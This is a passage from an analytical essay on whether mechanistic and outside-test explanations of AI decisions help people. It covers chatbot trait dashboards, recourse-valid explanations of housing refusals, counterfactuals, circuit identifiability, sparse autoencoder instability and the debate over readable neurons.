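Participants rated the diagram 6.0 out of 7 for helpfulness and wanted to use it again, but it had no detectable effect on what they did. Those who had it wrote 1.64 different prompts on average, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and ended up with similar chatbots. They were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Only their trust was higher, at 5.6 compared with 5.1, but this is weak evidence of an effect because they had started out slightly more trusting, and the change in trust during the session didn't differ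 significantly between the groups.

If the diagram did raise trust, the result would be mixed, because users didn't understand the chatbot any better. A company might still welcome the added trust. Calderon and Reichart list customers' trust among the business reasons for interpretability and cite Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad" tool as an example.

Karny and colleagues also report that people misjudge their chatbots, since participants' predictions differed from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. But the predictions rose and fell with the scores on every trait, and some of the mismatch may come from converting one scale to another. The scores are also predictions, made from the chatbot's activations, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the participants were wrong. Participants made their predictions before the diagram appeared and never repeated them, so the experiment can't show whether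 the diagram improved their judgement.

Two studies from 2026 tested participants' knowledge. In one, *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 32 people without AI training used a browser tool that shows a model's activations as words and lets users drag an activation from one prompt into another. Another 29 used Transformer Explainer, an established tool for teaching the parts of a transformer. On 13 questions about how language models produce text, the PatchLens group averaged 7.4 correct answers and the other group 8.7. The difference could be chance, but the data rule out an advantage for PatchLens of more than about a third of a question.

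The PatchLens group nevertheless rated its own understanding as highly as the other group did, and found the work less demanding. It was also far more active, with 21 of its 32 members writing a prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 in the other group. The questions covered only what both tools could teach, so they didn't test whether anyone could interpret the result of a patch. An earlier workshop with 13 philosophy students suggests that interpretation is the hard part. One student gave a model the pairs "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:", and found "steward" ranked highly in several middle layers, but didn't know whether this revealed anything general about the model.

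Scores were much higher in the other study, *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026), which used a second AI model to describe circuits and other analyses in plain language. Among 18 computer science students, novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly and the most experienced answered all of them correctly. This is encouraging for translations like those suggested for the bank and the hospital. But the study compared more and less experienced students, so it doesn't show how much the descriptions helped, and the questions may just have been easy.

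None of these studies tested whether people make better decisions, and there appears to be no controlled study, published in 2026 or earlier, of whether mechanistic explanations help lay users or professionals do so. A study could give loan officers files that include some mistaken recommendations, and compare how often they overrule the mistakes when given a plain-language mechanistic explanation, an explanation from outside tests, or no explanation. It would also have to count how often they overrule correct recommendations, because an explanation that merely made them suspicious would also lead them to overrule more mistakes.

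### A record of traits the user never stated

A chatbot's guess about someone's income normally exists only as numbers inside a running model. A dashboard turns that guess into a label that a company can store or use, and that anyone looking at the screen can read. Three participants in the dashboard study feared that advertisers would get the information. Participants also suggested adding ethnicity and nonbinary gender, which would make the dashboard more useful to some people but also make the information it shows more sensitive.

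Chen and colleagues argue that the controls can protect privacy because they change the activations without writing personal details into the chat history, which a company may keep and use for training. The controls do keep those details out of the history, but the company's computers must still receive the setting and calculate the percentages, and could record both.

If the dashboard classifies a poor user as wealthy, she can correct it only by marking herself as poor, which one participant thought might be uncomfortable. She might prefer a button that stops the chatbot from guessing, but the attempts to steer it towards "no information" failed, so such a button may not work yet.

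A deployer could reduce the risk by running the probes only when a user opens the dashboard and deleting the readings afterwards. It could also describe how a trait affects the answer and name the trait only if the user asks. Leaving out the dashboard would create less data about the user, but the chatbot would still make the same guesses. If the chatbot's picture of the user was always there, one participant said, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

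## A refused housing application: explaining from rules and outside tests

When written rules settle a decision and a language model only writes the letter, the reasons for the decision can't be found inside the model. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives an invented example from American public housing. A family has assets above the limit of $100,000 and also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact bars it from admission. Given the rules and the application, the open model Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit. This was true, and it cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the authority will refuse it again because of the home.

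The family has to change both facts, so a letter that names only one of them is no help. In the earlier bank example, by contrast, changing either the debt payments or the employment break would have got the applicant her loan, because the probability passed 50% only when both were present.

### When one reason is enough

Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites, with all other facts left alone, would turn the refusal into an approval. Let $x$ be the application, $D$ the decision rule, and $\Delta$ the facts that the explanation $e$ cites, leaving out any that define what the person is asking for. Then

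$$\mathrm{RV}(e) = 1 \iff \text{some } y \text{ has } D(y) = \text{allow} \text{ and matches } x \text{ on every fact outside } \Delta$$

The facts that define the request don't count, because a student who wants one kind of grant gains little from hearing that she could have applied for another.

A "reason" in this framework is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts are. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one fact from every reason. If it misses a reason entirely, that reason still guarantees a refusal. If it touches them all, the facts that stay fixed no longer contain a complete reason, so some change to the cited facts will succeed. The family's refusal has two reasons, each consisting of a single fact:

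| Facts the letter cites | Reasons it misses | Recourse-valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Home | No |
| Home | Assets | No |
| Assets and home | None | Yes |

A letter that gives only one reason therefore works only if that reason shares a fact with every other reason. Suppose the rules instead barred homeowners with large assets and homeowners with high incomes, and the family was barred by both. A full account of either rule would mention the home, and if the family gave it up, neither rule would apply.

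The result restates a known one from formal logic, so Arunkumar does not claim it as new theory. It is useful because anyone with the rules can work out, before a model writes an explanation, when a correct one will fail.

### Twenty models explain refusals

The experiment used simplified versions of seven rule systems, three covering eligibility for public housing, food assistance and federal student aid, and four controlling access to software. In six of them, when a refusal had more than one reason, citing a single correct reason almost never gave the person refused a way to change the outcome. The exception was a policy modelled on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the reasons all involved the user's role.

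Twenty language models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, received the rules, a request and the refusal, and wrote an explanation of two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program checked them against the rules. Arunkumar labelled 200 explanations by hand and agreed with the automated verdict on recourse for 95% of them.

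When a refusal had several reasons, the five frontier models gave recourse-valid explanations 92–99% of the time, and the eleven smallest models 23–70%. Four open models improved from 40–77% to 89–99% when they could reason before answering. But every group did worse as the number of reasons grew. The table shows the average share of recourse-valid explanations.

| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models |
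|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row is based on only 34 refusals, and the frontier models ran at low reasoning effort. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% on those refusals, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 78%.

Checking whether the stated reasons were true didn't expose the problem. When one explanation offered recourse and the other didn't, this check favoured the one that did about 49% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-6 Luna, acting as a judge, did little better (62%) when it rated whether the reasons were correct, but it reached 97% when it rated whether acting on the explanation would work. A weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached only 67% on that second question.

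Arunkumar tried asking three small models to tell the person exactly what to change, but this didn't help. They did far better, averaging 95%, when the prompt contained every reason, already worked out by the program. Without the rules, even Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, fell from 100% to 15% on the housing cases. A housing authority should therefore compute the reasons and use the model, if at all, only to put them into readable sentences.

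Recourse validity is also a generous standard, because any change to the cited facts counts, even one the letter never suggests. Arunkumar applied the changes the three small models proposed when asked what to change. The program approved 17% to 21% of the requests, although 25% to 34% of the explanations were recourse-valid.

Some families would be refused whatever they changed, for instance because of their immigration status. Under the simplified housing rules, facts that an applicant can't change were enough for a refusal in 86% of the cases with several reasons. That figure counts every combination of facts as equally likely, so it doesn't describe real applicants. A useful letter to such a family would say that no change would help, but the experiment didn't measure whether models say so.

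Arunkumar tested only written explanations of decisions made by separate rules, so extending the results to mechanistic explanations is an inference. Suppose a language model made the housing decision itself and had learned to refuse applicants who have large assets or own a home. If an analyst removed the direction for either fact alone, the model would still refuse the family because of the other, so testing directions one at a time would make neither fact seem to matter. If the analyst instead found a circuit running from the assets to the refusal, the finding could be faithful and still lead the family to run down its savings and be refused again because of the home. To prevent this, the explanation has to be complete enough to include the home.

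### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models that people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points system, rather than models that need a separate explanation. An interpretable model's calculation is its own explanation. In her view, a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten.

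Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, calling it a myth when the data are structured and the inputs meaningful. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. They predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

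Simple rules also leave less room for clerical errors. If people mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin argues on theoretical grounds that limited data often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model when an interpretable one performs as well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

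The housing rules already meet Rudin's standard, and the family's trouble began only when a language model summarised them. A program could print every rule that barred the family. But Rudin's advice on loans would not always prevent the same mistake. She describes a lender that refuses anyone with at least four bad past trades, and also anyone with a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. She writes that the lender needs to show a client only one rule that applies. That is enough to justify the refusal, but a client who falls under both rules could fix the problem they were told about and be refused again. A lender that follows the advice on Regulation B and gives at most four reasons runs the same risk whenever a fifth applies, as Arunkumar points out.

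### The smallest change that would alter the outcome

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue that a person affected by a decision may want to understand it, contest it or get a better result next time. They argue that none of these aims requires an account of the system's internal logic, which a layperson could hardly use anyway. They propose giving her a counterfactual explanation instead, which states how the facts would have had to differ for her to get another result. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan on an income of £30,000 a year but would have approved it at £45,000. The Court of Justice has since suggested that information of this kind may be enough under the GDPR.

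A computer searches for the smallest change that produces the other outcome. To compare changes in different units, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding them up like this:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

Here $x_k$ is the person's value for fact $k$, $x'_k$ is the altered value, and $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median distance of people's values from the median value. Suppose this distance is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt. A £15,000 rise in income then counts as 1.5, and a £4,000 cut in debt counts as 2. If either change alone would secure the loan, the search reports the rise in income because it is the smaller change.

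The applicant might find it much easier to pay off the debt. Rudin objects that the best advice is the change the applicant herself would find easiest, and the lender doesn't know which change that is. Wachter and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by recommending several different counterfactuals rather than only the nearest one.

A program that computes a counterfactual from the actual rules can't repeat the mistake in the family's letter, because the counterfactual has to reverse the decision. It would therefore name both the assets and the home. A counterfactual that a language model makes up about its own decision might not reverse it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found such counterfactuals unreliable, and Arunkumar describes them as often invalid or far from minimal.

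Even a correct counterfactual may be hard to act on. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that such explanations assume that a change in a recorded fact corresponds to something a person can do, and that the model will stay the same. If the family sells its home and keeps the money, it may no longer own property but still have too many assets to qualify.

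Counterfactuals can reveal discrimination in a simple system. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For the two Black students in their example, the smallest change that produced an average predicted grade was a higher exam score and being white. This showed that race affected the predictions without anyone having to examine the network's 941 weights. But race was one of only three inputs. The researchers also concede that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias, and may not be enough when it's important to understand how the system works.

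### When the application includes a letter

Both positions are harder to apply when the decision depends on free text. Suppose the housing authority also asks a language model to judge from a landlord's reference whether an applicant would be a good tenant. The reference reads: "She paid late twice while she was in hospital, but caught up both times. She needs notices in large print."

A rule system needs this information entered in fields. "Late payments: 2" leaves out the hospital and the repayment unless someone thought to add fields for them. Rudin offers a partial answer from her work on failures in New York's electrical grid. The records there included free-text repair tickets. Her team repeatedly reprocessed the data into meaningful inputs, and the team's most accurate models were simple.

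The authority could use a language model to fill in the boxes from the reference, then apply written rules to the answers. The tenant could check the completed boxes against the reference, which is much easier than checking a model's activations. However, filling in some boxes requires most of the judgement. For example, the housing rules require an answer on whether a home is "suitable for occupancy", and a model that supplies that answer has nearly decided the application.

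If the model judges the reference directly, the authority can still test it from outside by changing the text. LIME does this by deleting words, which often leaves broken sentences, and the bad grammar may itself affect the model's output. *LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces the words with fluent alternatives instead. On tasks about sentiment, toxicity and syntax, it beat ordinary LIME by 34% to 135%, and it frequently beat integrated gradients, which require access to the model's internals. Outside tests are therefore a stronger alternative to mechanistic interpretability than the older tools suggest, but some take a lot of computation. LIME and SHAP can need 100 to 1,000 runs of the model for a single classification, according to *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025).

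Testers also have to decide which changes to combine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) objects that tests that change one concept at a time miss interactions and can produce implausible cases because concepts tend to occur together. The family's refusal is an extreme example of a missed interaction, since changing either fact alone makes no difference. A program can check all 2,304 combinations of facts that the simplified housing rules allow, but a forty-sentence letter allows more than a trillion combinations of deletions.

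Outside tests can also leave the cause of an effect unclear. A name, as Veldanda notes, may signal cultural background and social class, and some names are more common in the training text. Paired résumés can show that a name changed the result, but not which of these differences was responsible. Similarly, if deleting the request for large print improves the tenant's rating, the model may be penalising a disability or the extra work for the landlord. The authority could test this by replacing the request with one that involves as much work but has nothing to do with disability, such as asking for every notice twice. This requires no access to the model's internals, but someone has to think of the replacement.

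The best reply from defenders of mechanistic methods is that a model's internals can suggest which outside tests to run. Rudin mentions a neural network for reading chest x-rays that was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment and not the patient's lungs. She thinks an interpretable model, or even a separate explanation of the opaque one, would have exposed this. Once somebody suspects the word, they can easily test it by covering it and running the network again. Likewise, if a feature for disability responded strongly to "large print", the housing authority would know which sentence to rewrite and what to vary.

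The x-ray case makes the reply plausible but doesn't show how often internals would help. Researchers could measure that by hiding faults in a model, giving two teams equal time to find them, letting only one team see the activations, and comparing how many faults each team finds. A misleading feature label would sometimes make the team with the activations look in the wrong place, but the outside test would usually catch the error before it reached an applicant.

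## Do mechanistic explanations survive testing?

If mechanistic methods often mislead, outside tests won't catch every error, and people who rely on the methods will waste a lot of effort. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether two analysts using these methods would find the same mechanism, whether the methods would also find one in a network that has learned nothing, and whether simpler tools work better.

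### Two circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one mechanistic explanation of a behaviour passes the field's usual tests. Statisticians call this identifiability, meaning that the evidence could in principle determine a single value for a quantity. The researchers used very small networks that compute logical functions, so they could list every candidate explanation instead of searching for a good one. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it inside the network, several algorithms fitted, and the same algorithm fitted in different places.

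A made-up network with four neurons shows how this can happen. A lender uses it to flag a joint loan application for review when exactly one of the two borrowers has signed. Each neuron is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds the values of "at least one signed", "only the first signed" and "only the second signed", subtracts the value of "both signed", and flags the application if the total is above 0.5.

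| Who signed | At least one | Both | Only first | Only second | Total, all neurons | Total, circuit 1 | Total, circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First borrower | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second borrower | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Circuit 1 consists of the neurons "at least one" and "both", and Circuit 2 consists of "only first" and "only second". A common test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. Both circuits pass in all four cases even though they share no neurons, and each stops working if it loses either neuron.

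Ablating single neurons in the complete network shows that neither circuit is the whole explanation. Without the "both signed" neuron, the network wrongly flags applications with two signatures, which circuit 2 does not predict. Without the "at least one signed" neuron instead, it still flags every application with exactly one signature, which circuit 1 does not predict. The network computes the answer in two ways and adds the results. Both circuits are easy to find among four neurons, but in a large model, a search that stops at the first small circuit to pass the test would miss the other one.

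A borrower can use either explanation, because both imply that adding the missing signature would clear the flag. But if a developer believes circuit 2 and removes "only the second signed" to stop the network from flagging those applications, the network will still flag them.

### Features that change with the random seed

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a "seed". Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and the same text, changing only the seed. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on a layer of neurons in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Features also differed across seeds in several layers of three models, with two datasets and several autoencoder designs. Top-*k* autoencoders depended on the seed more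 than those trained with the older penalty on feature strengths, even when both had a similarly small number of active features.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of what the model truly uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise finds that an autoencoder can work well without reproducible features.

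The 30% counts every feature equally, but Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that some features matter much more than others. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the output. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

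The unstable features weren't just noise, either. In artificial data with a known structure, different seeds recovered the same subspace (the same plane, for instance) but divided it into different features. Suppose a concept occupies a plane, and one run finds three features that point at 0°, 120° and 240°. Another run finds three at 60°, 180° and 300°. The similarity between the closest pair is the cosine of 60°, or 0.5, so a strict comparison would find no shared features. But take the activation (1, 0). The first run describes it with a single feature:

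$$(1, 0) = 1 \times (1, 0)$$

The second run needs two:

$$(1, 0) = 1 \times (0.5, 0.87) + 1 \times (0.5, -0.87)$$

If each analyst ablates every active feature, both end up at (0, 0), and the effect on the model's output is identical. They would agree about the effect of removing the concepts, even though they would disagree about how many there were and what to call them.

Different mechanisms can also be given the same label. Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work, gives the example of asking a model for the colour of grass. Several features respond to the word "green" and to green-related text. Their descriptions can be very similar even when their effects on the output differ, so two auditors who both report a "green" feature may have found different features.

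The list of 55 features disabled in the biography classifier is less authoritative than it looks, because an autoencoder trained from a different random seed would probably have given the reviewers a different list. The improvement in the worst group's accuracy is more reliable. It is measured from the classifier's answers, so a second team could check it without using the same features.

### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

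Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has the same problem, because probes, attribution scores, autoencoders and even causal analyses can all give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random.

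Some of these false findings come from searching too widely. If researchers test 16,000 features for a link to race, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by accident, they should expect about 16 hits even if nothing in the network is related to race. A feature's rank in such a search is therefore weak evidence unless something else confirms it. Ahsan and Wallace had such confirmation for the race feature they found in hospital notes, because the passages that activated it most strongly mentioned Black patients.

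Random networks also pass for a less accidental reason. Their layers scramble the text but usually preserve differences between inputs, so a probe could learn to tell "Her income was too" from "His income was too", and an autoencoder could find a tidy feature for the word "her". If a gender probe scored 90% on a trained model and 88% on random networks of the same design, the activations would contain information about gender in both cases, but the 90% score would be hardly any evidence that training had taught the model to represent it.

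Interventions don't automatically rule out chance findings. If a researcher patches every component of a random network and ranks the effects, some component will come first. A list of the ten most influential attention heads is therefore not a discovery until someone shows that the effects are larger, or concentrated in fewer heads, than expected by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, test it against a stated alternative hypothesis, and report how uncertain the result is. Nguyen and Tan's comparison with a random subspace was a simple test of this kind.

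The objection applies most strongly to explanations based only on reading the activations, such as the chatbot dashboard's percentages. It applies less to the preeclampsia graph, because suppressing the disease features changed the model's question in a specific and medically sensible way, which would be surprising in a random network.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

An explanation could be real and still be less useful than a cheaper tool. In AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering two Gemma-2 models towards a concept. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

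$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer that gets 2 for the concept and 1 for each of the other criteria scores 1.2, and a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero. Steering that forces the concept into every sentence therefore scores zero if it makes the text incoherent.

For steering a model toward a concept, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by further training. In a separate test of detecting concepts, simple methods such as the difference of means did best. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either test. Orgad and colleagues conclude more generally that prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary published on a Stanford website, mentions a broader criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

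MIB, another benchmark from 2025 (Mueller et al.), separately tests how well methods find circuits and how well they find a particular variable inside an activation. Methods based on attribution and methods that learn which components to switch off both did well at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search, which Nguyen and Tan used to find a race subspace, was the best at finding variables, but it needs examples of the variable in advance. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better for this than the raw values in the activation.

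In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results from an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary probes on the model's activations were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. Probes that used about 20 sparse autoencoder features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

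These comparisons mostly measure how well each method controls a model or detects concepts, so they don't show which method explains best. Prompting a model to write about dogs, for example, doesn't explain why it refused someone a loan. The detection results are more damaging to feature-based explanations, because a feature that detects its concept poorly is also a poor basis for telling an applicant that the concept counted against her.

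The earlier cases fit this pattern quite well. Ablating autoencoder features for race hardly changed the gaps in realistic clinical tasks, whereas Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in hiring with a refined difference of means. The models and tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But together with the benchmarks, it suggests that someone who already knows which concept to look for should try a simple direction first. The autoencoder's remaining advantage is that it can find concepts nobody thought to look for.

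### Give up, or aim lower?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) conclude that mechanistic interpretability is probably a mistake. They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, which may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. As evidence, they cite years of investment with little practical return and DeepMind's change of priorities. They would rather study what a model represents as a whole than analyze it neuron by neuron.

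This argument is strongest against the hope of explaining a model completely. If a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, a one-page summary has to leave most of it out. But someone refused a loan wants to know what made the difference to one decision, and the answer may be short even if the model is large. "The network flagged your application because only one of you signed" is a good explanation of one result, whichever circuit produced it. The approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer also finds directions in the activations and intervenes on them, so it has to pass many of the same tests.

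Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind (2025) drew a milder conclusion. They gave up full reverse-engineering as the main goal but kept working on model internals, choosing practical problems and trying the simplest method first. Orgad and colleagues take a similar view. With their checklist, researchers check whether a method beats prompting and further training, and whether its results hold across seeds. They also report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer, so even researchers who accept the standard often fail to meet it.

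I think the pragmatic position suits the cases in this field better, since several of them produced something useful from a partial explanation. But a team that stops as soon as a fix works may not find out why it worked, and somebody ought to explain results like the sudden rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate after its bias edit.

### The claim that neurons are already readable

Both positions assumed that individual neurons are mostly a mess. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, disputes this. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped build the case he now rejects. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

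A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata re-examined the neuron and concluded that it detects a V shape. This description also covers cases that "cats and cars" does not. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

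Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and thinks most apparently mixed neurons grew in a similar way. If he's right, researchers can study neurons directly, without an autoencoder to untangle them.

His best-known figure comes from what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. According to the essay, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron's two poles are its positive and negative values. It can have either because a neuron in such models multiplies two weighted sums. If the sums are 2 and −1.5, for example, the neuron adds −3 times its fixed list of numbers.

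The 90% is a percentage of poles, not of whole neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and in some of those the two jobs would be unrelated. A pole with small related offshoots still counts as having one main job, so the result also depends on what the auditors accept as related.

Press reports contrasted the new figures with 1.7%, the share of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons that Cammarata's group at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. He now estimates that about 70% of the same model's neurons have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500 that he examined with modern AI tools. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way. But the two percentages measure different things. In 2023, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron, and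 the 1.7% refers to the 5,203 neurons whose descriptions captured more than half of the variation in their activity.

A neuron can easily fail the older 2023 test and still respond mainly to one thing. Suppose its strengths on four texts are 0, 0, 8 and 6, with the 8 for "iy" and the 6 for "do it yourself". The description "responds to the letters iy" predicts 0, 0, 8 and 0. The squared error is 36 and the total variation around the mean of 3.5 is 51, so the description explains 1 − 36/51, or 29%, of the variation. It would fail the 2023 test, but Cammarata would probably count the neuron as clean, with an offshoot. Thezvi therefore warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

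Neel Nanda also objected to the definition of a single-meaning neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he found the work interesting but the definition too loose, and that several of the examples still looked mixed to him. An example in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account, shows how hard it is to judge whether a neuron has a single meaning. It imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then suggests a common factor, that all of them are manufactured in Italy. An inventive enough reader could find a common factor in almost any list. To tell a real one from an invented one, researchers need to predict the neuron's response to new items before looking, as with the pool table.

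Nanda also worries about completeness. Someone may understand part of what a neuron does but miss what it does in combination with others, and a thousand neurons form almost half a million pairs. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. That can be true even if 90% of neuron poles have a good label, because the labels don't explain what the model does with the neurons together.

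Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks to acquire or partner with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Later evidence on neurons

Goodfire followed on 10 November with a technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. It includes random directions as a baseline, which answers part of the dead-salmon objection, and evaluates descriptions partly by how well they predict when a neuron will fire. Cammarata is one of the five authors, so the paper makes the same case in more detail and is not an independent replication.

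Two other groups have found support for parts of it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit made of neurons needs no more units than one made of autoencoder features. Their work appeared at a conference before the essay came out. About a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", small sets of neurons encoded the step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer.

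The other study, from Anthropic, is Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). It looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

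This figure doesn't confirm the 90%, because it measures something else. A neuron could have five unrelated functions over a large body of text and still perform only one at a time. But this figure may be more useful to a person who wants one decision explained, since she needs to know only what the neuron contributed to that decision.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tested whether neurons selected without labelled examples are useful in practice. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. These are respectable results for units that need no extra training, and they are consistent with DeepMind's preference for ordinary probes when labelled data is available.

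Readable neurons would remove one source of disagreement between analysts. Neurons are part of the model, so everyone who studies it starts with the same list, whereas two autoencoders can produce different lists. Analysts could still find several circuits that pass the same test. Every neuron in the lender's signature network had a clear meaning, yet the network contained two such circuits.

### When two honest auditors disagree

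Suppose the bank that refused a loan after a break in employment hires two auditors, each with a separately trained autoencoder. Auditor A reports a feature for interrupted employment, and Auditor B reports one for caring for a child. When each auditor ablates the feature they found, the probability of refusal falls below 50%. The auditors have named different mechanisms, although neither has made a mistake or concealed anything, and the bank has to decide what to tell the applicant.

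The useful thing to compare is what each explanation predicts:

| Case | Auditor A's prediction | Auditor B's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant, with all traces of the break deleted | Approval | Approval |
| This applicant, with university study in place of childcare | Refusal | Approval |
| An applicant who mentions a child but never stopped working | No effect | Higher chance of refusal |

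The auditors agree on the top row, so the bank can already tell the applicant that it would have granted the loan without the break. She doesn't need to know which feature is real. It also doesn't matter to her if the auditors' features are two ways of dividing the same plane, because then no test of the model's answers would tell them apart.

The other rows matter if she wants to complain of sex discrimination, and the bank can settle them by running those files. If the study year also leads to a refusal, Auditor B's label was too narrow. The result could also fall between the two predictions, which would suggest that both features contribute.

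A developer who wants to repair the model needs more agreement than the applicant does. Removing "interrupted employment" might also disable a legitimate check on whether someone currently has an income, while removing "caring for a child" might leave the penalty for illness in place. Two edits can fix the same refusal but produce different decisions on thousands of other files, so the developer has to compare them on a broad sample. Anyone who uses a feature as an alarm in a running system also needs to compare on a broad sample, because the alarm is meant to catch unfamiliar cases.

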